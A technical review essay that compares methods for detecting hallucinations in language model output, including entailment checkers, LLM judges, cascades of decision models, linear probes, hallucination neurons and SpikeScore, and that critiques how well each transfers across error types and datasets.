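An entailment checker's verdict depends only on the document and the claim. If a leaflet misprints a bridge's opening year as 1947 and a summary repeats it, the checker receives the same two texts as it would if the bridge had really opened in 1947, so it must give the same verdict. Even a better checker couldn't detect the error without a second source.

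The leaflet also doesn't include the user's two-sentence limit, so a checker that reads only the leaflet can't detect an ignored instruction. An evidence checker can find some reasoning errors if it uses earlier sentences of the response as the premise. The best evidence checker that Tong and colleagues tried performed close to chance on maths problems.

Searching more widely helps only if someone has written down the relevant evidence. For *JuICE* (2026), native speakers marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 responses about life in four countries. One response said modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles, which Korean annotators marked as unnatural. On the marked errors, a claim verifier reached an F1 of only 0.20 with evidence from Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search.

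### Deployed checkers on different tasks

Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025), in *HalluMix*, tested seven ready-made checkers on 6,500 examples, half of them hallucinated. Each example consists of documents and a response, and comes from a dataset of sentence pairs, question answering or summaries. Overall accuracy ranged from 73% to 82%, but it varied far more between sources:

| Accuracy | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | Summaries of government reports |
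|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | 88.5% | 92.0% | 59.7% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 88.0% | 91.2% | 50.9% |
| Patronus Lynx 8B | 69.9% | 89.0% | 94.3% |
| Vectara HHEM-2.1-Open | 83.3% | 81.8% | 91.5% |

The top two check each sentence separately and flag the response if any sentence fails. On summaries they caught nearly every hallucination, so most of their mistakes were false alarms. Emery and colleagues suggest that sentences lose their context when checked alone. For example, a checker can't verify "It opened in 1937" without the text that identifies "it". False alarms would also build up over many sentences if each one added another chance of error. Lynx and HHEM, which did much better on long summaries, read the whole response at once.

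The benchmark's hallucinated summaries are genuine summaries paired with unrelated documents, which should make them easier to spot than an error such as a wrong closing time. Emery and colleagues also added ten irrelevant passages to each faithful example but none to the hallucinated ones. This makes correct responses harder to verify, and a detector trained on the benchmark could learn to treat the extra passages as a sign that a response is faithful. Emery and colleagues work for the company that makes the winning detector, Quotient Detections, though it led by only 1.3 percentage points.

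All the errors in HalluMix are faithfulness errors, so the large differences in the table come from changes in task and source rather than error type.

### Entailment checking against other methods

Cherif compared six detectors on 600 answers from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The questions came from TruthfulQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and ARC-Challenge (school science).

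| Detector | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|
| Self-evaluation (the model rates its own claims) | 0.69 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.64 |
| Entailment checker | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 |
| Judge | 0.51 |
| Retrieval and verification | 0.45 |

The pooled figures can't show that self-evaluation works better than outside evidence, although this ranking seems to favour it. The models hallucinated on 93% of the TruthfulQA answers, 74% of the Natural Questions answers and 2.5% of the ARC answers, so a detector that ignored the answers and ranked them by dataset alone would have a pooled AUROC of 0.91, well above all six.

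Cherif also reversed the scores of the last three methods because they seemed inverted. Retrieval and verification had a pooled AUROC of 0.45 after the reversal, so it must have had one of about 0.55 before. The reversal made the pooled result worse, although it improved the method's result on TruthfulQA from 0.38 to 0.62.

The entailment checker's AUROC was 0.62 on TruthfulQA but 0.41 on Natural Questions, worse than guessing. Its hallucination scores averaged about 0.9 for right and wrong answers alike. By Cherif's formula, scores this high mean the checker found little support for almost any answer, which would be expected if it lacked suitable passages. Cherif gives nearly the opposite explanation, that the checker rates fluent text as well supported. Under either explanation, the result is weak evidence of how well the checker would compare a summary with its leaflet. The experiment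 also varies the subject of the questions without separating error types.

### A separate question for each error type

Decision models are judges that choose between fixed labels and return a probability for each, without writing text. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues compare five of them with GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model that writes out its verdict. They sort errors into five types. The two factual types are contradictions of known facts and fabrications, which include claims that nobody can verify. The other three are faithfulness, reasoning and instruction errors.

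The 9,852 test items come from six benchmarks, including HADTest, for which Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert a single error into each hallucinated response. The table gives balanced accuracy for GPT-6 Sol and three of the decision models. A cascade, explained below, combines several decision models.

| Error type | Benchmarks | GPT-6 Sol | Perplexity Decider | Jev | GPT-6 Luna | Best cascade |
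|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | FAVABench, HADTest | 82% | 79% | 75% | 78% | 82% |
| Fabrication | FAVABench, HADTest | 82% | 80% | 81% | 83% | 85% |
| Faithfulness | RAGTruth | 83% | 83% | 83% | 64% | 85% |
| Reasoning | ContraDoc, ROSCOE | 77% | 73% | 69% | 67% | 73% |
| Instruction | IF-RewardBench | 79% | 71% | 62% | 54% | 72% |

GPT-6 Sol has the most even results across error types. GPT-6 Luna ranks first at detecting fabrications but is little better than guessing at detecting ignored instructions, because it wrongly flagged 89% of the responses that had followed their instructions.

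Systems with equal scores can make opposite kinds of errors. On RAGTruth, Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the responses without hallucinations, while GPT-6 Sol missed only 5.9% but wrongly flagged 28.8%. Perplexity Decider also had more trouble with responses that contained fewer hallucinated passages. It caught 96% of RAGTruth responses with at least three but 57% of those with one.

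Most of the differences between rows could come from the benchmarks as well as the error types. Fabrications and contradictions, the two kinds of factual error, allow a fairer comparison because both appear in the same datasets. On HADTest, all six judges did 12 to 18 points better on fabrications than on contradictions. On FAVABench, where the errors arose naturally, there was no consistent gap. The fabrications inserted into HADTest may be easier to spot than natural ones.

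Liu, Xue and colleagues also tried three ways of combining the best three decision models for each error type. In majority voting, all three judge every item. In arbitration, two models judge each item and the third decides only if they disagree, which gives the same verdicts as voting for about half the cost. In a cascade, the strongest model judges first and passes the items it is least confident about to the second, which can do the same with the third.

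Cascades beat voting on every error type. They also beat GPT-6 Sol on fabrications and faithfulness errors, by 2.6 and 1.9 points, and roughly matched it on factual contradictions. On these three types they cost 1.2% to 3.3% as much as GPT-6 Sol. But the best cascade for reasoning errors passed no items on, so it consisted of Perplexity Decider alone, and the gain on ignored instructions was only 0.7 points. The researchers chose the share of items to pass on using the test data, although choosing it by cross-validation lowered the results by at most 0.52 points. They also chose and ordered the models separately for each error type, which isn't possible when the type is unknown.

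The experiment tests only type-specific detection, because every prompt names the error to look for. Under the reasoning prompt, for instance, a factual error doesn't count by itself. A monitor could ask all five questions, but false alarms would add up. On HADTest, GPT-6 Sol wrongly flagged 12% of clean responses as contradictions and 7% as fabrications. Its false alarm rates were 29% for faithfulness errors on RAGTruth, 13% for reasoning errors on ContraDoc and 28% for ignored instructions. If these rates applied to one stream of responses and the mistakes were independent, asking all five questions would flag 64% of correct responses. The same calculation gives 30% for Perplexity Decider, which misses more errors.

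Researchers also cannot use these data to test a single question that covers all types of error. A response that IF-RewardBench marks as clean has followed its instructions, but it may still contain a wrong date. If a judge looking for any hallucination found that date, the benchmark would count this correct detection as a false alarm. To fix this, annotators would have to check every item for every type of error.

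### One judge looking for every type

In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) had reviewers do this for Trajel, a dataset of 225 records of AI agents working together on industrial maintenance tasks. Of these records, 224 have complete labels. In one record, an anomaly-detection tool returns nothing for a chiller, but the agent that writes the final answer reports anomalies.

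The next table gives the published results and adds a last column calculated from the same counts. That column shows how often the judge flagged a record containing each type of error, whichever type it named.

| Error type | What goes wrong | Records with the error | Judge named the type | F1 for the type | Judge flagged the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | An agent skips a required step or claims to have done it | 95 | 82% | 0.784 | 96% |
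| Factual | A claim contradicts the data | 65 | 77% | 0.719 | 95% |
| Scope | An agent acts outside its role | 48 | 67% | 0.719 | 96% |
| Logical | A conclusion does not follow | 21 | 19% | 0.258 | 90% |
| Referential | An agent cites an earlier result or entity that never appeared | 17 | 18% | 0.222 | 76% |

The judge rarely labeled logical errors as logical, but it flagged 19 of the 21 records that contained one. Naming the type of error seems to be harder than noticing that something is wrong. When the judge and the reviewer both found an error, they chose exactly the same types in 82 of 141 cases (58%).

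The judge also flagged 36 of the 71 clean records, so the last column alone overstates its value to a monitor that needs only an alarm. Its balanced accuracy was 71%, and its yes/no F1 was 0.855, compared with 0.812 for flagging everything. Nearly half the hallucinated records contained several types of error, so an alarm on a record with a logical error may have been triggered by a different error. There are also too few logical and referential errors for precise estimates.

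The judge's prompt included the expected answer, which a monitor wouldn't have. The prompt also defined two error types differently from the paper. "Scope", for example, meant answering a different question instead of acting outside an agent's role. Badave and colleagues describe the human review as blind, but according to their protocol, each reviewer's file included the judge's verdict, with an instruction to ignore it at first. That could have raised the agreement between the reviewers and the judge.

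They also trained an entailment checker that uses the earlier steps as the premise and the current step as the hypothesis. It should suit referential and logical errors, but they report only an overall AUROC of 0.69.

### Whether naming the types helps

Giving a judge a list of error types might help it find problems it would otherwise miss, or might distract it from problems not on the list. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with explanations of moral judgments about pictures. They introduced errors by removing a reasoning step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. A judge then checked the explanations under three prompts.

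| Prompt | Missing steps caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught | Clean explanations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for any factual or logical error | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Defines all three types | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Also directs attention to missing steps | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

Defining all the error types helped the judge detect each one without causing more false alarms. Adding emphasis on missing steps helped it catch more of those errors but made it worse at the other two types. Compared with the general question, this focused prompt caught slightly more contradictions but raised far more false alarms, so balanced accuracy on contradictions fell from 78% to 66%.

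The definitions covered exactly the errors that Park and colleagues had inserted, so the large gain doesn't show how the judge would handle a type of error the definitions left out. They acknowledge that the errors that most need detecting are the ones an operator hasn't anticipated.

*JuICE* tested how describing error types in the prompt affects a judge, the open model Gemma 4 31B. The prompt gave definitions and examples of seven categories, two superficial and five more subtle. Compared with a plain request to find errors, this raised recall by 4.5 points on superficial errors and 6.8 on subtle ones, but lowered overall precision from 60% to 52%. When the prompt contained examples of superficial errors only, recall fell in four of the five subtle categories. The effect was probably small, because overall recall barely changed (from 34.0% to 33.9%), but it suggests that a partial list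 can narrow what a judge notices.

The evidence therefore best supports giving a monitor a prompt that defines every known error type and emphasizes none of them. Explicitly asking it to report anything else that is wrong also seems sensible, but neither study tested this.

### The price of broad coverage

In the comparison by Liu, Xue and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol averaged 2.1 seconds per call and Perplexity Decider averaged 0.3. At the prices they used, asking all five questions about one response would cost about 1.5 cents with GPT-6 Sol and 0.01 cents with Perplexity Decider. The five calls can run at the same time, so extra questions increase the cost more than the delay. But if a model writes ten sentences and waits for a verdict after each, the checks would add about 21 seconds with GPT-6 Sol or 3 seconds with Perplexity Decider.

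Cherif counts the entailment-based evidence checker as needing no extra runs of a language model, although it uses one to split the response into claims. Cherif also proposes a router that sends low-risk answers to this checker and the rest to sampling or self-evaluation. The router's estimated AUROC is 0.634, at about 60% of the cost of using self-evaluation for every answer. That estimate is an average of the three methods' AUROCs, weighted by how often the router uses each, so the AUROC calculated from their combined scores could be quite different.

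A monitor needs to search for evidence mainly to detect factual errors. A judge can find faithfulness, instruction and many reasoning errors using the supplied document, the user's prompt and the response, which are already available. Without outside evidence, GPT-6 Sol had a balanced accuracy of 80% on the inserted contradictions in HADTest but 67% on the natural ones in FAVABench. Searching might improve the FAVABench result, but each claim would take longer to check.

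## Probes trained on some errors and tested on others

A probe doesn't need a source document or a search engine, and a linear probe takes less than a millisecond to score hidden states once they have been computed. But probes learn from labelled errors, and developers can only label the kinds they have already found. A probe is a general detector only if what it learns from one kind of error also applies to others. The experiments below test post-hoc detection, in which the probe scores a finished answer.

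### How a linear probe works

To train a linear probe, a developer collects N answers and sets yᵢ to +1 if answer i is hallucinated and −1 if it is correct. From each answer, the probe reads one hidden state, hᵢ, often the one at the last token. Training then looks for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

(1/N) × Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2) × ‖w‖²

The first term penalises scores with the wrong sign. If w·h + b is 2, a hallucinated answer adds 0.13 to the sum and a correct one adds 2.13. The second term, called regularisation, keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples.

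The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states. To compare two probes, researchers compute the cosine of the angle between their directions:

cos(w_A, w_B) = (w_A·w_B) / (‖w_A‖ × ‖w_B‖)

A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and a cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles. In a space of about 4,000 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.013.

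Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and probe A used the first while probe B used the second. Their directions would be orthogonal. If factual errors raised only the first number and reasoning errors only the second, each probe would miss the errors the other detected. But if every error raised both numbers, both probes would detect every error, and their directions would still be orthogonal. A low cosine between two probes' directions therefore suggests that they won't transfer, but only testing each probe on the other's errors can show whether they do.

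### Conflicting results in 2024

Orgad and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), trained a probe on each of a wide range of question sets and tested it on the others. Probes transferred mainly between tasks that call for similar skills, such as recalling facts, and in many cases where they seemed to transfer, they did no better than a score based on token probabilities. The researchers concluded that a model has several separate mechanisms for encoding truthfulness instead of a universal one.

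*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports more encouraging results. (The hyperplane is the boundary where a linear probe's score is zero.) The researchers trained a single probe on more than 40 datasets and found that adding datasets improved it more than adding examples from the same datasets.

A third study from that year, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, looked only at tasks where the model is given a text to work from. Probes trained on one or two of the three tasks did not work on the rest. They failed even though all the errors were faithfulness errors, which is just one of the four main types.

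### Different directions for different datasets

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues compared the probes' directions to try to explain such failures. They trained a probe on each of seven datasets: three of general knowledge, two of maths problems, one of biology questions and one of questions about passages. Probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed to transfer between these and the biology or maths datasets.

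Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues call near-orthogonal. That is a loose use of the term, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees and far higher than chance would produce. The pair with the highest cosine, above 0.7, also transferred well. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59, so differences in direction account for about a third of the variation in transfer.

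The maths results fit the idea that each error type has its own direction, because mistakes in maths problems are mostly reasoning errors, but the biology results don't fit it. The biology probe was as isolated as the maths probes, even though a wrong answer about a protein is a factual error, like a wrong answer about a bridge. Azizian and colleagues plotted the hidden states and found that they clustered first by dataset and only secondarily by whether the answer was right.

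### The RAGTruth shortcut

A probe can exploit such clusters if some tasks produce more errors than others. Dubanowska and colleagues demonstrated this on RAGTruth with a rule that flags all responses describing structured data and no others. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of these responses, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. The rule had an AUROC of 0.71. SAPLMA scored 0.70 on the same data, and ReDeEP, which estimates how much the model relies on the supplied text instead of its own memory, scored 0.73 to 0.75. One version of ReDeEP scored only 0.40 within the structured-data task.

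A linear probe on a single hidden state could also detect with perfect accuracy whether the prompt contained structured data, so a trained detector could easily learn the same rule.

Five detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD's questions about passages. Dubanowska and colleagues also trained detectors on each RAGTruth task and tested them on the other two. A linear probe averaged only 0.58 on the task it was trained on and 0.52 on the new tasks. This second experiment is weak evidence against transfer because the probes had learned little that could transfer.

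### Prepared answers and a single direction

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, obtained much stronger results within each dataset. Their models did not write the answers. Each model read prepared answers, some correct and some hallucinated, from TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. The simplest detector used the mean shift

δ = average hidden state of hallucinated answers − average hidden state of correct answers

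and scored each answer by how far its hidden state lay along δ. The results below are averages over three models and three datasets.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along δ | 0.834 |
| Linear probe without regularisation | 0.928 |
| Linear probe with regularisation | 0.952 |
| Linear probe without regularisation, after removing δ from the hidden states | 0.499 |

The result in the last row follows almost entirely from algebra, although Lee and colleagues take it as evidence that a single direction dominates the signal. Removing δ gives the two groups the same average hidden state. The loss function above is then lowest at w = 0, so the best linear probe gives every answer the same score. This would happen on any dataset, however complicated the signal.

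The practical finding is better supported. Within a dataset, neither a small neural network nor a dozen more complicated designs did better than the regularised linear probe. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.61, so it doesn't explain the probe's success.

The mean-shift directions from different datasets had an average cosine similarity of only 0.12. Even when Lee and colleagues adapted the probes with 500 labelled examples from the new dataset, the average AUROC on one model was 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on the full dataset. Probes moved from TruthfulQA, which supplies no source text, to FaithDial, which does, scored 0.68, and probes moved the other way scored 0.72. A developer would not have 500 labelled examples of an error type they had not yet seen.

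### Whether error types explain the different directions

The cosines could be low because each dataset contains a different type of hallucination, or because the datasets differ in format, style and labelling. To test this, Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories. The directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.85, about seven times the average between datasets. They conclude that differences in hallucination type, more than artefacts of the datasets, make the directions orthogonal.

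The test can't support that conclusion. Both halves of TruthfulQA have the same type of error, but they also have the same format, style of answer and labelling method. A high cosine could come from the shared error type or from these other similarities.

Two other results in the paper come closer to separating error type from format, and both are evidence against error type as the main explanation. HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial both consist of conversations based on supplied knowledge, so their errors should resemble each other more than they resemble those in TruthfulQA. But their directions have the lowest average cosine similarity of the three pairs, 0.09, compared with 0.13 and 0.14 for the pairs that include TruthfulQA.

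The second result comes from a small experiment on 817 TruthfulQA examples, in which the researchers compared prepared answers with answers the model had generated. The full probe had an AUROC of 0.943 on the prepared answers, but the mean-shift direction learned from those answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on the generated ones, no better than guessing. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the drop, because a single direction is weaker than a full probe even on prepared TruthfulQA answers, where it scored about 0.82 for a closely related model.

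| Directions compared | Error type | Format | Origin of the answers | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of TruthfulQA | Same | Same | Same | 0.85 |
| HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial | Similar | Both dialogue | Different datasets | 0.09 |
| Prepared and generated TruthfulQA answers | Probably the same | Same questions | Different | −0.10 |

The directions can therefore become orthogonal even without a clear change in the type of error. A model may process its own words differently from someone else's, or the prepared errors may contain traces of how they were written. In either case, a probe that monitors a model's own output needs to be trained on that kind of output. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to prepared answers.

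### Two studies of hallucination neurons

Other research looks for a few individual neurons that predict hallucination, out of the hundreds of thousands in the feed-forward parts of the layers of a model with a few billion parameters. Researchers measure how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output, then train a probe on these contributions with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with non-zero weights are the "hallucination neurons".

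Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, concluded that these neurons are not useful beyond the dataset they came from. But Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found at least partial transfer.

| | Vaddi and Vaddi | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Trivia, law, finance, science, morality, code | Trivia, biomedicine, web questions |
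| Answer formats | Free answers, multiple choice and fixed labels | Short free answers |
| Models used to test transfer | Five | One |
| Questions used | Sample of 1,000 per dataset | Only those the model always or never answered correctly |
| Mean AUROC, same dataset | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Mean AUROC, new dataset | 0.56 | 0.73 |

The choice of datasets probably explains much of the disagreement. The tasks in the first study's six datasets include judging the sentiment of financial news, choosing the correct summary of a legal ruling and deciding whether code has a security flaw. They differ in both subject and answer format. All three datasets in the second study consist of questions with short factual answers.

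Vaddi and Vaddi's best transfer result, between law and science, fits this explanation. A probe trained on law had an AUROC of 0.70 on science, and one trained on science had an AUROC of 0.72 on law. They suggest that the probes transferred because both subjects involve structured logical reasoning. A simpler explanation may be that these are the two multiple-choice datasets.

Answer formats might also explain Vaddi and Vaddi's strangest results. On one model, a probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgments, far worse than guessing. They infer that some neurons signal an error in one domain and a correct answer in another. But suppose the model says "yes" too often when asked whether code is flawed, and "no" too often when asked whether an action is wrong. A probe could learn from the code dataset that "yes" means an error, and would then tend to flag correct moral judgments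 as errors. Neither explanation is certain, and some of the tests had as few as 26 examples.

The code dataset also lowers the averages. A probe trained and tested on code had an AUROC of only 0.59, so there was little to transfer. Without code, probes average 0.82 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.59 on new ones, which is still a large gap.

The design of the second study makes transfer easier. Cavus and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions where all ten were right or all ten were wrong, which removed cases where the model was unsure. They also counted refusals as wrong answers, so a probe that had only learned to recognise "I don't know" would transfer well between datasets without detecting any false statements.

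Two studies disagree about whether probes transfer between trivia and biology questions. Azizian and colleagues found that they transferred poorly, whereas Cavus and colleagues found that their trivia probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on biomedical questions, higher than its 0.81 on trivia. Their biomedical probe reached 0.97 on its own dataset but only 0.63 and 0.65 on the other two. Right and wrong answers were apparently unusually easy to tell apart in the biomedical data, which may help explain why the studies disagree.

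Neither study of neurons tests transfer between error types under controlled conditions. The study that found poor transfer changes several things at once, and the study that found better transfer covers only factual errors.

### Different neurons with the same information

Azizian and colleagues also trained probes with mostly zero weights. For most pairs of datasets, less than 15% of the selected dimensions overlapped, and they took this as further evidence of separate mechanisms.

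The neuron results show why this inference is risky. Of the 22 neurons Cavus and colleagues selected across three datasets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the probe had not selected. When several neurons contain nearly the same information, this kind of training keeps one somewhat arbitrarily and drops the rest. Repeating the selection on resampled data from a single dataset produced noticeably different neurons each time.

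The probe trained on biomedicine and the one trained on web questions had no neurons in common. Yet the web-question probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on biomedicine, and the biomedical probe had an AUROC of 0.65 on web questions. As in the two-number example, the probes read different numbers that rise and fall together.

### A threshold may not transfer even if the ranking does

A developer usually has to choose a threshold on known errors. The results from Cavus and colleagues show how much this can matter:

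| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Biomedicine | 0.87 | 78% |
| Trivia | Web questions | 0.72 | 65% |
| Biomedicine | Trivia | 0.63 | 50% |
| Biomedicine | Web questions | 0.65 | 50% |
| Web questions | Trivia | 0.68 | 62% |
| Web questions | Biomedicine | 0.81 | 54% |

In the last row, the probe ranks answers well, but its threshold is wrong for the new dataset, so its classifications are barely better than guessing. A few labelled examples from that dataset would be enough to correct the threshold. Without them, the good AUROC is of little use for monitoring.

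Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six of seven datasets and tried to set thresholds in advance that would let no more than 30% of the wrong answers in the seventh pass as correct. With the default threshold, 34% of wrong answers passed on average, and at least 69% passed in the worst fifth of the tests. A standard calibration method reduced the average to 25%, but at least 47% still passed in the worst fifth. A stricter method, designed for new tasks, reduced the average to 9%, but a monitor using it would raise false alarms on 76% of correct answers.

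### One probe for text from many models

Probes transfer better when the new text comes from a different model but the task stays the same. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained linear probes on 15,090 RAGTruth responses by six models. They took hidden states from a separate "observer" model rather than from the model that wrote each response. They fed the observer the documents, question and response, averaged its hidden states over the response, and applied the probe to the average.

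The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.89 with four observers. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the same observers directly whether the response contained unsupported claims, the AUROC was only 0.42 to 0.73. The hidden states evidently contained information that was missing from the observers' answers.

Leaving one of the six writing models out of the training data lowered AUROC by only about 0.02. This suggests that a probe can learn something about faithfulness errors that isn't specific to one writing model. Results varied more across tasks, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.88 for descriptions of structured data, 0.86 to 0.87 for question answering and 0.77 to 0.84 for summaries. All three tasks were in the training data, so these differences don't measure transfer to a new task.

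These scores are much higher than the 0.64 to 0.69 that Dubanowska and colleagues got within a task from linear probes trained on the same benchmark. The two experiments used different models and different amounts of training data. Some of the gap may also come from the mix of models that wrote the responses. GPT-4 hallucinated in 9% of its responses and some weaker models in more than half, so a probe can score higher by recognising a weaker model's style.

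The threshold was again less reliable than the ranking. With a threshold of 0.5, the best probe had an F1 of 0.76 on the whole test set. F1 fell to about 0.40 for the two writer models that hallucinated in only about 10% of responses.

### Errors inserted on request and errors written by people

A probe that learns how errors were produced may fail on errors produced another way, even if they are the same type. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) examines this possibility using a sentence encoder instead of hidden states. A sentence encoder is a separate model that turns a text into a vector, so that texts on similar subjects have similar vectors.

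For a question q and a response r, the detector takes the direction from the question's vector to the response's. It compares this with μ, the average direction for question-answer pairs known to be sound:

Γ = cos(vector of r − vector of q, μ)

A low value of Γ suggests that the response has moved somewhere unusual. Marín predicts that this will catch responses that use vocabulary foreign to the correct answer. In one example, someone who is asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works describes the correction of badly folded proteins. The method should miss a wrong answer that closely resembles the right one, because a sentence encoder groups texts by how words are used, not by whether they are true. For example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" both look like plausible answers to a question about Australia's capital.

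Errors written on request can leave traces in the text. To avoid this, Marín uses errors made by a non-expert who answered questions from memory. This produced 212 pairs of correct and false answers in nine subjects, with similar average lengths for the two kinds of answer.

According to the May 2026 version of the paper, the same direction works across subjects when the errors depart clearly from the subject matter, but not when the labels capture traces of machine writing or mix clear departures with subtle factual errors. If this also holds for probes on hidden states, some failures to transfer may be due more to how researchers make benchmarks than to the nature of hallucination.

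However, all 212 human-written errors came from one person, while the correct answers came from authoritative sources. A detector could separate the two by style, and it would then work across subjects just as well as one that had found a real sign of error. People's guesses may also differ from a model's mistakes, so the dataset can't replace errors that models make in normal use.

### SpikeScore

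Another approach is to accept that a probe's scores are unreliable on new data and look at how they change. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* introduces SpikeScore, which is based on the observation that a model tends to contradict itself more when a conversation begins with a wrong answer. It works as follows:

1. Train a probe on one dataset. The main version uses SAPLMA, a small neural network that reads the hidden states at the last token of an answer.
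2. Let the model answer a new question.
3. Continue the conversation with 19 prepared follow-ups, such as "Great! Continue." and "Reflect on what you've said so far." This gives 20 answers in all.
4. Use the probe to give each answer k a score S_k.
5. Calculate the sharpest bend in the sequence: SpikeScore = the largest value of |S_{k+1} − 2S_k + S_{k−1}|.
6. Flag the original answer if its SpikeScore is above a threshold.

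Suppose five successive answers have the scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The sharpest bend is at the peak, where |0.3 − 2 × 0.8 + 0.3| = 1.0, so the SpikeScore is 1.0. If the scores instead rise steadily (0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65, 0.8), the SpikeScore is 0.

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the SpikeScore unchanged. This helps with new data, because a probe may give higher scores to all maths answers than to all trivia answers, and that difference cancels out. But if a model consistently defends the same false answer for 20 turns, the scores may not spike. SpikeScore will therefore probably miss the same errors as methods that compare samples.

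In one example, the model tries to name a musical about L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology. It first answers *The Book of Mormon*, then corrects itself with the right title, and on the next turn returns to *The Book of Mormon*. The reversals produce a spike even though the conversation ends with the wrong answer.

The researchers trained a probe on each of six datasets, which covered trivia, common sense, maths and questions about passages, and tested it on the other five. The table shows the average results.

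| AUROC on datasets not used for training | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA alone | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Best training-free score | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| ICR Probe | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| SpikeScore | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

SpikeScore performs much better than SAPLMA, although both use the same trained probe. Its lead over ICR Probe, which tracks how the hidden state changes from layer to layer, is much smaller and almost disappears on two of the models. Unlike SpikeScore, ICR Probe needs no follow-up turns. But ICR Probe scored only 0.58 on the prepared answers used by Lee and colleagues, even when trained on the same dataset, perhaps because it was designed for text that the model generates itself.

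Training and test data are split by dataset, so the averages don't show how SpikeScore handles an unseen error type. The closest test applies a probe trained on CoQA, whose questions are about supplied passages, to competition maths. With Llama-3.1-8B, SpikeScore reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.74, depending on the random choice of follow-up prompts. The best training-free score reached 0.69 on the same maths dataset. The advantage is modest, but many ordinary probes would fail after such a change of task.

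The paper also proves a lower bound. Suppose the average SpikeScore is at least twice as high for hallucinated answers as for correct ones, and its standard deviation is at most 2.5 times as large. If the standard deviation for correct answers is also no more than 20% of their average, and the scores are independent, a hallucinated answer outscores a correct one with a probability of at least

1 / (1 + (2.5² + 1) × 0.2²) = 0.775

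The researchers checked these conditions on their six datasets. Checking them for a new type of error would require labelled examples, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for unseen types.

SpikeScore can use perplexity instead of a trained probe. Perplexity requires no training, so its averages should vary only because each one leaves out a different test dataset. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average is 0.81 when CoQA is left out and between 0.63 and 0.70 otherwise. These averages imply an AUROC of 0.03 on CoQA, which is not credible. Either the left-out dataset affected the calculation in some undescribed way, or some of the figures are wrong. The main version of SpikeScore also has its highest averages when trained on CoQA, so those averages call for some caution too.

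### The cost of follow-up turns

SpikeScore needs 19 extra answers for every answer it checks. If they are about as long as the original, the model has to write 20 times as much text. It also has to process a conversation that grows with every turn. The user must either wait for this hidden conversation to finish or read the answer before it is checked.

Shorter conversations would require less computation. In most tests, AUROC levelled off after 15 to 20 turns, and sometimes fell slightly in longer conversations because correct answers also began to produce spikes. A developer could stop at 15 turns with little loss in AUROC, but the model would still have to generate 14 extra answers.

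### Training on more varied errors

Collecting more kinds of labelled error is also expensive, but the developer has to do it only once. Azizian and colleagues tested this approach by training a probe on six datasets and applying it to a seventh. It did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh dataset itself. A more complex detector, which could choose among 16 small networks, did no better than the linear probe. Even when the researchers used labelled answers from the seventh dataset to find the best combination of the other six datasets' probe directions, the result was still worse than the probe trained on the seventh.

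This is compatible with the 2024 study of more than 40 datasets, because adding training datasets can improve a probe's performance on new data and still leave it well behind a probe trained on the new data. The six datasets are also not very varied, since two cover maths and three cover general knowledge.

Training on varied errors works much better when the training data includes examples of everything the probe will encounter. A single probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well as seven separate ones, so a probe trained on every kind of error loses little performance when the kind present is unknown. Performance drops much more on unfamiliar data, though there are exceptions, such as entity probes that also detect mathematical errors.

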